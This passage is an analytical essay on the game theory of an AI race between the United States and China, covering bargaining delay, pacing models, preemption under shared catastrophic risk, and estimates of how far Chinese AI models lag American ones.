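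Private information changes how patience affects delay, though not always in the same direction. Under the Coase conjecture, bargainers who do not know the worst terms the other would accept still agree at once as their losses from delay fall to zero, the opposite of what happens in a war of attrition. According to Fearon, this result holds under fairly restrictive conditions: one side makes all the offers, only the other side has private information, and both know that a deal would benefit them. Two governments that both make offers and both hide the worst terms they would accept do not fit those conditions, and models closer to their situation have some equilibria in which delay grows without bound as patience increases. He also cites work by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, who found that when bargainers are unsure about each other's strategies, almost any set of bargaining rules leads to something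 like a war of attrition. He concludes that the theory gives no unambiguous answer, since patience can lengthen negotiations but does not have to.

Negotiators can compromise on a cap on computing power by choosing a figure between their two proposals. They can do the same with the start date of a pause, but moving the date changes the size of the gap between the states that the pause freezes, so the compromise may be worth much less to one side than it looks.

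The model also assumes that states lose only a fixed amount for each year without a deal, and that the deal they finally reach is as good as it would have been at the start. But an AI race might cause a disaster in the meantime. Suppose that each year of racing in the illustration carries a 3 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out everything the deal would have brought to either state. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the average wait falls from 5.6 years to 3.3. More importantly, the average wait no longer grows without limit as the states become more patient. It never exceeds about 8.3 years, because patience raises the value of what a disaster would destroy as well as the value of the prize. These results hold only if both governments believe in the risk.

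The rivalry in the model also has no end date. Fearon finds that if the gains from cooperation vanish after a fixed time, states agree sooner when that time is shorter. If the two states in the illustration expected the gains to end after five years, the better deal would be worth at most 0.95 more than the worse one at a 2 percent discount rate, instead of 10. A state loses roughly that much by waiting one year. A head of government who expects decisive AI within five years might therefore have little reason to haggle, however patient they are.

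The same short period makes the limit harder to keep. Once the remaining time is shorter than the detection lag, a state can cheat without ever being punished. Fearon thinks this problem matters little in practice, since it disappears if nobody knows the exact last date, and nobody knows when AI might settle a rivalry. But he leaves out the possibility that the winner of an AI race keeps a lasting advantage. The model also doesn't allow for inspection becoming harder, which Gan expects to happen as a pause goes on.

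### Trade talks, borders and oil quotas

Fearon's best evidence for hard bargaining comes from trade. He found that the last three rounds of global trade talks before he wrote stalled mainly over who would make concessions, rather than over monitoring or enforcement. Deadlines that the negotiators set themselves were largely useless. In the Kennedy Round, the key concessions came only in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let self-imposed deadlines pass three times, each waiting for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that governments bargained hard because they expected to live with the terms for a long time.

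Fearon himself raises the objection that governments do not negotiate seriously when they expect the other side to cheat, so studies of serious negotiations will mostly find cases in which cheating was not the main worry. Fear of cheating might still be the bigger obstacle overall, because it could have kept other talks from starting. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom similarly argued that states promise only as much as they expect to be able to enforce. A good record of compliance might then reflect how little they promised. Fearon replies that if fear of cheating were blocking very valuable agreements, governments should be visibly frustrated and looking for better ways to monitor each other. He thinks the early Cold War arms race does not fit that description well, since some American officials preferred to hold out for a Soviet retreat.

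Testing whether patience lengthens bargaining requires a measure of patience. Fearon uses a rough substitute, how long the parties would expect an agreement to last. Governments often settle quickly on short-lived matters such as joint intervention in currency markets. Disputes about borders, where a settlement is supposed to last indefinitely, can go on for decades, as between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands. Civil wars are similar, because the factions have to agree on a constitution meant to last. This pattern fits the idea that patience lengthens bargaining, but territory and control of a government are also harder to divide than a currency intervention, and people fight over them for reasons of identity. Either difference could produce long standoffs even if patience had no effect. Fearon treats the comparison as preliminary.

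The patient students in Hafner-Burton and colleagues' experiment made a similar trade between speed and terms, though they were not holding out against anyone.

Patience may be especially likely to delay agreement in two-sided rivalries. In talks among many states, a state that holds out too long risks the others signing without it. Fearon notes that this risk acts much like a higher discount rate and pushes states to settle. France and Germany threatened to go ahead without Britain in the 1980s, during negotiations over the European single market. Neither the United States nor China faces a comparable threat over an AI limit, because a limit that left out either would do little to stop the race.

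So far both sides have been equally patient. In Rubinstein's model, if one side is more patient, it gets the larger share. *Rewarding Impatience* (Blaydes 2004) uses a simple version of Fearon's model to show that impatience can be the advantage when a prisoner's dilemma follows the bargaining. The enforcement condition suggests why. In the earlier illustration, with a detection lag of one year, a state that discounts at 50 percent will cheat unless it gets a share of at least 0.29. A state that discounts at 10 percent would comply even with a share of zero, because it fears the race more than it wants the quick gain. If the patient state wants a deal that holds, it has to offer the impatient one enough to keep it from cheating.

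Blaydes applied the theory to the Organization of Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), whose members agree on how much oil each may produce. Every member gains if all hold back, but each is tempted to pump more. She treated poor, populous and unstable countries as impatient and found that OPEC allowed them to overproduce, as her model implies when impatience exceeds a certain threshold.

Criticism has somewhat weakened this evidence. Goodrich (2006), in *A Comment on 'Rewarding Impatience'*, identified computer-related errors in the statistics, corrected them, and re-estimated the results with controls for fixed differences between countries. Blaydes (2006) replied in *'Rewarding Impatience' Revisited* that this criticism concerned the statistical section of her article. Her theory does not depend on the statistics, though they are the basis for her claim to have tested it.

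*The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Colgan 2013) raises a more basic difficulty. It reports four tests and finds that OPEC has little or no effect on how much its members produce. If that is right, poor members may overproduce because poor oil exporters generally do, not because of a bargain. Blaydes's OPEC study also concerns who gets the better terms and does not test whether patience delays agreement, which matters more for AI. Still, Blaydes's model suggests that a state known for patience, whether it leads or lags, may get a worse offer than one that seems ready to break the limit at any moment. Governments could therefore have reason to look less patient than they are.

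### Pacing without a treaty

Governments might also restrain themselves without negotiating, if each fears the consequences of the race enough. The economists Fudenberg and Koh studied this possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), a response to Amodei's essay. In their model, each of two firms chooses at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability people can handle safely, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

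There is no risk of disaster as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or grows as the firm moves further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits rise at a rate α with its own capability and fall at a rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing.

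Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing. Two firms that are level at the threshold pace by advancing exactly as fast as safety does, at speed g. If one firm is ahead, the follower races and the leader picks a point at which to slow down and let it catch up. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the risk with an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much as a race with its actual, changing risk.

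When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms race. Profits grow faster by exactly this amount when both firms race than when both pace, so at a lower hazard both prefer racing and neither wants an agreement to pace. People outside the firms may badly want one, but the model leaves out their losses. The paper notes that pacing would be easier to support if firms took those losses into account.

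Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable, and both firms would be better off if they both paced. But a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up growth at a rate of (1 − g)α, which is more than the risk it avoids, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the rival responds by slowing too. In one numerical example, the leader starts slightly ahead and right at the safety threshold. If it slows down and the rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only about 1.5 percent, but it is enough to make racing the better choice against a rival that will not slow down.

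Above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer stable, because the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if the follower keeps racing.

Greater patience favours pacing in this model because racing brings the extra profits early and the worst risk late, as the firms move steadily further above the safety threshold. A firm with a high discount rate takes the profits and gives the later risk little weight. The table illustrates this by changing only the discount rate and keeping the other values from the example just described (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, and a risk that rises in proportion to the distance above the safety threshold). The cutoffs are discount rates of 0.5 and 1. The unit of time is arbitrary, so the rates are not yearly percentages.

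| Discount rate per unit of time | Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | Only racing |
| 3 | 0.90 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 1.26 | Only pacing |

The effect depends on the risk getting worse as the race goes on. If the rate of disaster jumps to a fixed level as soon as a firm passes the threshold, neither cutoff depends on the discount rate. Patient and impatient firms then face the same three regions. A government that believes AI is either safe or dangerous, with nothing in between, has no reason on this account to become more cautious as it becomes more patient.

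Faster progress in safety also favours pacing, mainly because firms then give up less speed by pacing. But when risk rises in proportion to how far capabilities are ahead of safety, racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Pacing also has to begin before capabilities get too far ahead. When safety is far behind, the leader in the pacing equilibrium races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and too much exposure to disaster.

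Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. AI companies use systems internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it. Rivals can see only what a firm has deployed. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds up a lead equal to the length of the lag times (1 − g) before its rival notices and races too, and the rival never closes that gap. The lag has the same role, and the same kind of limit, as the detection lag in Fearon's enforcement phase. Pacing fails at any lag if the risk is too low, survives any lag if the risk is high enough, and in between survives only if the lag is short enough.

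Patience matters here even when the risk is constant. With the same values of α, β and g and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing survives lags of up to 0.17 units of time at a discount rate of 10, 0.61 at a rate of 3, and 1.41 at a rate of 1.5. Patient rivals can tolerate more secrecy, although their patience did not change the cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company. The equivalent for states would be inspectors with access to unreleased systems, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

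The players in this model are firms that maximise profits, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Some differences between states and firms would help pacing. A government presumably cares about the people a disaster would kill, not just lost income. Rival states may also gain much less than firms do from advancing together, if each wants to be stronger than the other. As β approaches α, the lower cutoff falls towards zero, so almost any risk makes mutual pacing better than a mutual race. The upper cutoff does not change, and the two states would still need to trust each other to slow down.

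Other features of the model fit states badly. When pacing works, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and both continue as equals. A leading state would have to give up its lead, and the model leaves out the military danger of doing so. It also leaves out bargaining, because both sides know from the safety threshold exactly how fast to go. Fearon notes that an obvious common standard like this can speed up a negotiation. In practice, nobody can measure the level of AI capability that people can safely handle, and leading and lagging states have opposite reasons to distort their estimates. They would probably end up bargaining over where the threshold lies, with the same incentive to hold out as before.

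## When caring about the future favours racing

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, patience favours pacing because a race brings its extra profits early and its worst dangers late. But in a race that one state can win for good, the costs come early and the benefits continue for as long as the winner stays ahead, so a patient state may have more reason to race than an impatient one.

Suppose control of the best AI brings benefits of 1 a year forever, and a limit would give a state half of them. If the state races, it has a 60 percent chance of winning all the benefits and a 40 percent chance of getting none, and it takes a one-off loss of 1 from extra spending and disruption. Before that loss, racing brings it 0.1 a year more than the limit on average. At a discount rate of 2 percent, that gain is worth 5 today, five times the loss. At 50 percent it is worth 0.2, a fifth of the loss. The state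 would race if its discount rate were below 10 percent and accept the limit if it were higher.

The example also assumes that nobody can make the winner share. The rival has a 40 percent chance of winning, so a limit that split the benefits 60 to 40 would give each state what it expects from a race and save both the cost of racing. But the commitment problem makes such a split hard to rely on. If an outside power could enforce the split forever, patience would give neither state a reason to race.

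### Fighting as an investment

Economists first worked out this argument for conflict in general. In the model in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996), the waste from a conflict grows as the rivals value the future more. It also grows with their initial resources, how fast those resources can grow, and how effective conflict is. The model does not show that patience makes conflict more likely, because its rivals cannot settle.

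In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000), the rivals choose between war and settlement. Both gain in the short run by settling and sharing what there is today. But settling also means giving up the chance of a permanent advantage, and the rewards of war compound if doing better than an opponent today makes it easier to do better tomorrow. Two rational, well-informed sides may therefore fight. Skaperdas (2006) contrasts war with armed peace, which tends to preserve the status quo.

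*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) models two rivals who contest a prize in every period. Neither can commit to disarming, so both keep spending on arms even if they settle. A fight destroys part of one period's prize, but the winner takes the whole prize in every later period and no longer needs arms. Suppose the periods are years, the rivals together spend E a year on arms, and the discount rate is r. The spending that a fight would end is then worth E/r today, and the rivals fight when this is larger than the value the fight would destroy. For example, if they spend 10 a year and a fight would destroy 100, they fight at any discount rate below 10 percent. Their odds of winning make no difference, because a settlement can divide the prize according to those odds.

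Patience also raises E. When the rivals choose how much to spend on arms and a fight destroys half of a year's prize, lowering the discount rate from about 11 to about 5 percent doubles their spending. In a 1953 letter that Powell (2006) quotes in *War as a Commitment Problem*, President Eisenhower wrote that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship, but the United States kept paying for deterrence and did not attack.

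An AI limit would also have running costs, such as inspections and a programme kept on standby in case the other side broke the limit. A patient state that expected to end these costs by winning the race would give weight to decades of savings. But racing also costs money every year until somebody wins, and in Gan's example each state spends more when both race than when both pause. The savings are therefore a reason to race only for a state that expects the race to end.

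McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students in Los Angeles. Pairs of students competed for 100 points a round, and each paid a fee of 30. They chose once, at the start, between "split" and "flip". If both chose to split, each earned 20 in every round. If either chose to flip, another 30 points disappeared, and a computer randomly picked a winner, who took the rest of that round's prize and all 100 points in any later round. The loser earned nothing more. After each round, the match continued with a fixed probability. The table shows what a student would earn on average.

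| Chance of another round | Average earnings if both split | Average earnings if either flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 50 percent | 40 | 55 |
| 75 percent | 80 | 155 |

Students flipped much more often when the match could continue than when it could not. Overall, they flipped about as often when the chance of continuing was 50 percent as when it was 75 percent, although flipping paid much better at 75. About 54 percent of the students flipped more often at both of the higher probabilities than at zero, and 7 percent never flipped. The experiment shows that most people respond to this incentive when a game includes it. It does not show that governments face the same incentive, and a student who lost a flip gave up a few dollars.

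*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) used the same three probabilities in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that people were less opportunistic when the game was more likely to continue. The two results are compatible because a player who is cheated in a prisoner's dilemma can retaliate in the next round, while the loser of a flip is out of the game. McBride and Skaperdas add that when both sides survive, peaceful and warlike outcomes can be stable at the same discount rate. They also expect patient rivals to have more reason to pay for courts and other institutions that could enforce long-term agreements.

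### Acting before the balance shifts

A state may also want to win now because it expects to be weaker later. Powell shows that a large, fast shift in power can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other. The rising state would like to avoid war by making concessions. It can concede everything it has today, but it cannot credibly promise to keep making concessions once it is stronger. If today's concessions and the future ones it can credibly promise are worth less than what the declining state could secure by fighting now, the declining state fights. This happens when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting.

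In one example, two states share benefits of 1 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of them. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 30 percent chance from next year on. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year to it. If it waits, its rival can get 0.56 a year by fighting and will demand at least that much, which leaves the declining state at most 0.44. It chooses between 0.56 a year from now on, and at most 1 this year followed by at most 0.44 a year. It fights if its discount rate is below about 27 percent. At a higher rate, a large enough share of this year's benefits would persuade it not to fight.

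The size and speed of the shift matter as much as patience. In this example, even an extremely patient state would keep the peace if its chance of winning fell by less than 25 percentage points. Powell finds the same threshold for wars that start because striking first helps, since a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike. For AI, the declining state would be a leading state that expects to lose its lead, and "fighting" could mean sprinting towards a decisive system or sabotaging the rival's programme. This argument gives the leading state a strong reason to rush if a single generation of AI systems could reverse the balance of power, but little reason if each generation shifts it only slightly.

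*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested the prediction about patience in an experiment based on a model of Fearon's. Two anonymous students, A and B, divided a resource worth 1 in each period. A proposed a division and B accepted or rejected it. If B rejected it, both paid 0.2, and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for that period and every later one. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30 percent in the first period and 70 percent after that, so B was strongest at the start. After each period, the game had a 30 percent chance of continuing in some sessions and a 70 percent chance in others.

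Thirty-six students played at each probability, in sessions of twelve. Each student played everyone else in the session, then did so again in a second pass. They earned $10 for coming and $1 per point in one of the two passes, chosen at random. In theory, B should reject every first offer when the game is likely to continue, even an offer of the whole resource. When the game is likely to end, B should accept any offer of 0.73 or more. The table shows how often B rejected the first offer in the second pass.

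| First offer to B | 30 percent chance of continuing | 70 percent chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Any offer | 51 percent | 63 percent |
| At least 0.5 | 45 percent | 61 percent |
| At least 0.7 | 35 percent | 61 percent |

B rejected more offers when the game was more likely to continue, as the model predicts. Chance might explain the small difference across all offers, but not the 26-point difference for generous offers. The model predicted the details less well. B accepted many offers that a perfectly calculating player would have refused. When the game was likely to end, A offered only 0.63 on average, less than the minimum B should have accepted, so the model predicts many of the rejections in that column.

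In the first pass, the two groups rejected 55 and 54 percent of the time overall, and Tingley attributes the later difference to learning. Students in a game theory class who played after a lecture on repeated games were about 9 percent more likely to reject than those who played before it, but this difference was within the margin of error. Officials with long experience of rivals might behave more like the experienced players, though the experiment included no officials.

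The players also could not negotiate the shift in power. Tingley mentions work by Chadefaux showing that the commitment problem can disappear when rivals can bargain over the distribution of power itself. A cap or ratio on AI development is such a bargain, so the experiment is better evidence of why states would want one than of whether it would hold.

### Would a lead in AI last?

Patience matters much less if the winner's advantage is temporary. The table illustrates this with the present value of a lead worth 1 a year.

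| Discount rate | Lead lasts 3 years | Lead lasts 10 years | Lead lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2.9 | 9.1 | 50 |
| 5 percent | 2.8 | 7.9 | 20 |
| 20 percent | 2.3 | 4.3 | 5 |

A permanent lead is worth ten times as much to a state that discounts at 2 percent a year as to one that discounts at 20 percent, but a three-year lead is worth only about 1.3 times as much. The claim that patient states will race therefore depends heavily on how long an AI lead would last.

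Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case that racing could produce a lasting lead before arguing against it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. Supporters of racing expect it to automate most work and greatly speed up science and the economy, which would bring military superiority. They also think AI could soon improve AI research itself, so a small lead would quickly become a huge one. The winner would then have a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage".

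Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a decisive advantage may require a very large lead. If AI improves in steps, a state at step 30 might dominate a rival at step 15 but not one at step 29. Military strength also depends on many drones and other weapons, and better software does not immediately produce factories to build them. A large lead is hard to keep, because rivals can steal a model or train their own on its answers. In 2025, AI companies were generally at the second or third of five security levels, and only the fifth would stop the best-resourced states. A state that feared imminent domination could also sabotage its rival's data centres or attack them with missiles.

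These points make a lasting lead less likely but do not rule it out. Security could improve, perhaps with the help of AI. A short lead might also be enough if the leading state used it to do something irreversible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves warn that AI could help find an opponent's nuclear missiles and submarines, which would make a disarming strike more tempting. The dispute is mostly about whether a state could turn a lead of months into a permanent political victory before others copied its systems or attacked it, a question that no past technology settles.

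Rapid self-improvement of AI would help a leading state pull away, but it would also make the state more likely to lose control of its own systems, and a government that does not control its AI has no strategic advantage. Even if a state won the race and its systems did what it wanted, some dangers would remain, including misuse of AI, a preventive war started by the loser, and a gradual transfer of power from people to AI systems.

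Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn these arguments into changed payoffs for the basic game. Supporters of racing would give a state 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. The dangers lower mutual racing from 2 to 1, and the doubts about a decisive advantage lower racing alone from 4 to 3. A state that expects its rival to hold back then gains nothing by racing, but only because racing alone and mutual restraint are tied at 3. A government that valued a lone lead even slightly more than mutual restraint would be back in the prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, so they don't show how close the two values are.

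### Racing despite a shared disaster

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows that the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states may not make both more careful. Two players each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe, and the first player wins a prize V while the other gets nothing. Otherwise both suffer a loss D. The expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I for the player that deploys and −(1 − π)D for the player that waits.

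The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying is better than coming second whenever V is larger than I/π, however bad the disaster would be. But deploying has a positive expected value only if V is larger than [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players rush to deploy even though they expect a net loss.

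Suppose I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 200. The suicide region runs from a prize of 12.5 to 62.5. With a prize of 50, deploying is worth −10 and coming second is worth −40, so both players rush. If D doubles to 400, players still rush at any prize above 12.5, but deploying is worth more than zero only above 112.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the region. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that does not strike can expect to survive, so a worse war makes a first strike less attractive.

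Tan points out that this cancellation does not depend on how patient the players are. Patience does affect the value of the prize, V. If AGI would bring the winner 1 unit a year forever, V is 50 at a discount rate of 2 percent and 5 at 20 percent. In the illustration, the patient state would rush and the impatient one would wait.

A state that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If a disaster meant a loss of 200, and the state put the chance of safe deployment at 80 percent for itself and 70 percent for its rival, going first would reduce its expected loss by 20. That is more than the cost of 10, so it would deploy even if AGI had no economic value. The more it feared a disaster, the stronger this reason would be.

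The model describes the end of a race and assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy with the same risk. In the illustration, if the rival would wait too, waiting is worth 0 rather than −40, and neither player should deploy for a prize of 50. Tan contrasts this model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players have not yet started racing. In their model, mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from AI is larger than the advantage of going first. The suicide region also disappears if the states share the prize. In the illustration, giving 44 percent to the player that comes second is enough, but nobody can enforce that share between rival states.

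The assumption that both players lose everything by waiting is also doubtful. A state might think that living under a dominant rival would be bad but far better than extinction, and that racing would make extinction more likely. It could then sensibly hold back even if its rival was certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do in that case.

Patience can favour a limit when racing risks a lasting disaster for both states. In the illustration at the start of this section, the state had a 60 percent chance of winning everything in a race and would get half under a limit. Suppose the race could also end in a permanent disaster for both states, which the limit would avoid. If the chance of disaster is below about 17 percent, racing still brings more benefits a year on average, and a more patient state is more likely to race. If the chance is higher,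 the limit brings more on average, and a more patient state gains more by signing. If both states would recover from the disaster within a few years, a patient state might accept that temporary loss for the sake of a permanent prize.

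## What it means to expect to catch up

The state in the last illustration knew its odds of winning the race, but a real government has to estimate them, and people use "the gap" for several different quantities. The capability gap is the distance between the two countries' best AI systems on some scale of ability. The lag is how long ago the leading state was at the lagging state's present level. Catch-up time is how long the lagging state would need to reach the leading state's present level if the leading state stopped. The chance of parity is the probability that the lagging state ever catches up while both keep developing AI. Expected catch-up is a government's belief about parity, which it may base on the wrong one of these quantities.

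The capability gap, the lag and the chance of parity can change independently. If AI in both countries began to improve twice as fast and the lagging state stayed six months behind, the capability gap would double. A state that makes most of its progress by copying the leader can also have a short lag but almost no chance of parity.

### Copying and original research

In the economic model behind Gan's agreement game, a lagging state progresses in two ways. Its own research raises its capability at speed a. Diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leading state, closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap G each month. The lagging state therefore advances at speed a + δG.

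If the leading state halts, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed. A small slice of the gap, dG, takes dG/(a + δG) months to close. Adding up the slices from G down to zero gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a

The ratio u compares diffusion with the lagging state's own research at the moment of the halt. If the lagging state was keeping pace with the leader until then, its lag was G/(a + δG) months. The catch-up time would equal this lag without diffusion, but is longer with it, because the lagging state has less left to copy as it gets closer and its progress slows toward the pace of its own research.

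The table illustrates this for a state with a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve months. The gap starts at 100 points. Each month the lagging state closes 13.3 percent of the remaining gap through diffusion and another 3.4 points through its own research.

| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Monthly progress from diffusion | Monthly progress from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
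| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The catch-up time of about twelve months is an assumption. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project, along with a lag of four to eight months, and calculated what share of the lagging state's progress would have to come from diffusion for both to be true. That share is 94 percent with a four-month lag, about 80 percent with a six-month lag, and 58 percent with an eight-month lag. Nobody has measured the real share, and the catch-up time depends heavily on it. In Gan's fuller version of the calculation, where research speeds up over time, a state six months behind catches up in 12 months if diffusion supplies 81 percent of its initial progress, in 7.6 months if it supplies 41 percent, and in six months if it supplies none.

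If a leading state slows to a speed ν without stopping, the gap G changes by ν − a − δG each month and settles towards (ν − a)/δ. If ν is at least a, the lagging state never overtakes. If ν is smaller, it eventually overtakes unless the leading state reaches some final goal first.

In the illustration, the leading state was advancing by 16.7 points a month before it halted, and it needs to advance by only 3.4 points a month to stay ahead. At 2 points a month, it would lose its lead after about 18 months. At half its old speed, it would stay ahead indefinitely, but the catch-up time would fall from 12 months towards 6.8. The lag would fall only from 6 months to about 4.5, so a government that tracked only the lag would underestimate how exposed it had become.

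The minimum speed is even lower in Gan's fuller version, where the leading state stays ahead if it puts about 0.86 percent of its computing power into making AI more capable, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If it puts in 0.5 percent, the lagging state overtakes it after about 20 months. The minimum is so low because Gan assumes that the lagging state's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leading state's full speed and that extra computing power has diminishing returns.

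The same condition applies when both states race at full speed. Diffusion brings the lagging state closer but can never bring it level, so a government that expects to catch up without a limit on AI development must expect its own research to become faster than the leading state's. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, similarly called for more breakthroughs that originate in China. The model leaves out luck, and one unexpected discovery could put a lagging state ahead, at least for a while.

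### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single index. On that index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Two government institutes, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British AI Security Institute (AISI), have newer figures. CAISI estimates each AI model's ability from its results on benchmark tasks, much as a student's ability is estimated from exam answers. It then finds the American model of similar ability and measures the lag as the time between the two releases. CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. AISI tested both models on hacking tasks for *How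 Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

| Source | Chinese models tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to December 2025 | Best models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking only | About 4 months |
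| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |

AISI put the lag at 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the lag on hacking seems to have shrunk. But American companies released two models in April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match them. That July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested a newer Chinese model and found it significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

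Other estimates are much smaller. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua's AI industry research institute, told China Daily that the lag was about two to three months. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, measures the performance gap as a percentage. The gap fell from 9 percent in May 2026 to 6 percent in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and to about 3 percent after DeepSeek released a new model in September. The 2.7 percent Stanford figure that Qi cited dates from March, two months before Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent.

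The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included two that had not leaked into training data. On one of them, which involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100, so those tests can no longer separate the two, and an average over many tests this easy will make almost any gap look small.

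Developers' own lists of benchmarks can make their models look better than they are in the same way. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. Kimi K3 also came third on an independent general index, so Moonshot's choice of benchmarks doesn't fully explain the result, but the model did badly on the institutes' hacking tests.

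Points and percentages do not convert into months at a fixed rate. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured a gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index and a lag of four months. Epoch AI had earlier found that the frontier gained 14 points a year after September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. The frontier was probably moving faster in early 2026, or in jumps. Epoch AI also found that the best score had recently grown almost twice as fast as before, so the same gap in points now means a shorter lag than in 2023.

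Edwards and Emberson compared open models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. Most leading open models are Chinese, so people often quote the gap between open and closed models as China's lag behind the United States. But the index also includes an open American model and a Chinese model available only through Alibaba's service.

All these measurements use released models. A forum discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, shows how much this can change the estimated lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored slightly higher on one general index than a model Anthropic had released in February, which suggests a lag of under two months. But Anthropic was already using a stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, and counting it brings the lag to roughly six months. This estimate is informal and depends on guesses about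 when each company finished its models. It is more certain that comparing released models understates the lag, at least if American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese ones do.

### Chips and copying

The United States and China are much closer on AI benchmarks than in computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 percent. American export controls are part of the reason. The Hudson Institute published an estimate that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that this could rise to 17 times by 2027. Yet American companies "can't seem to pull away in capabilities", according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (August 2026).

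Gan's model offers an explanation. When a lagging state gets most of its progress from diffusion, its lag depends much more on how fast knowledge spreads than on its own research. In the earlier illustration, a 25 percent cut in the lagging state's research would eventually raise its lag from 6 months to only 6.4, while halving the rate of diffusion would double the lag to 12 months.

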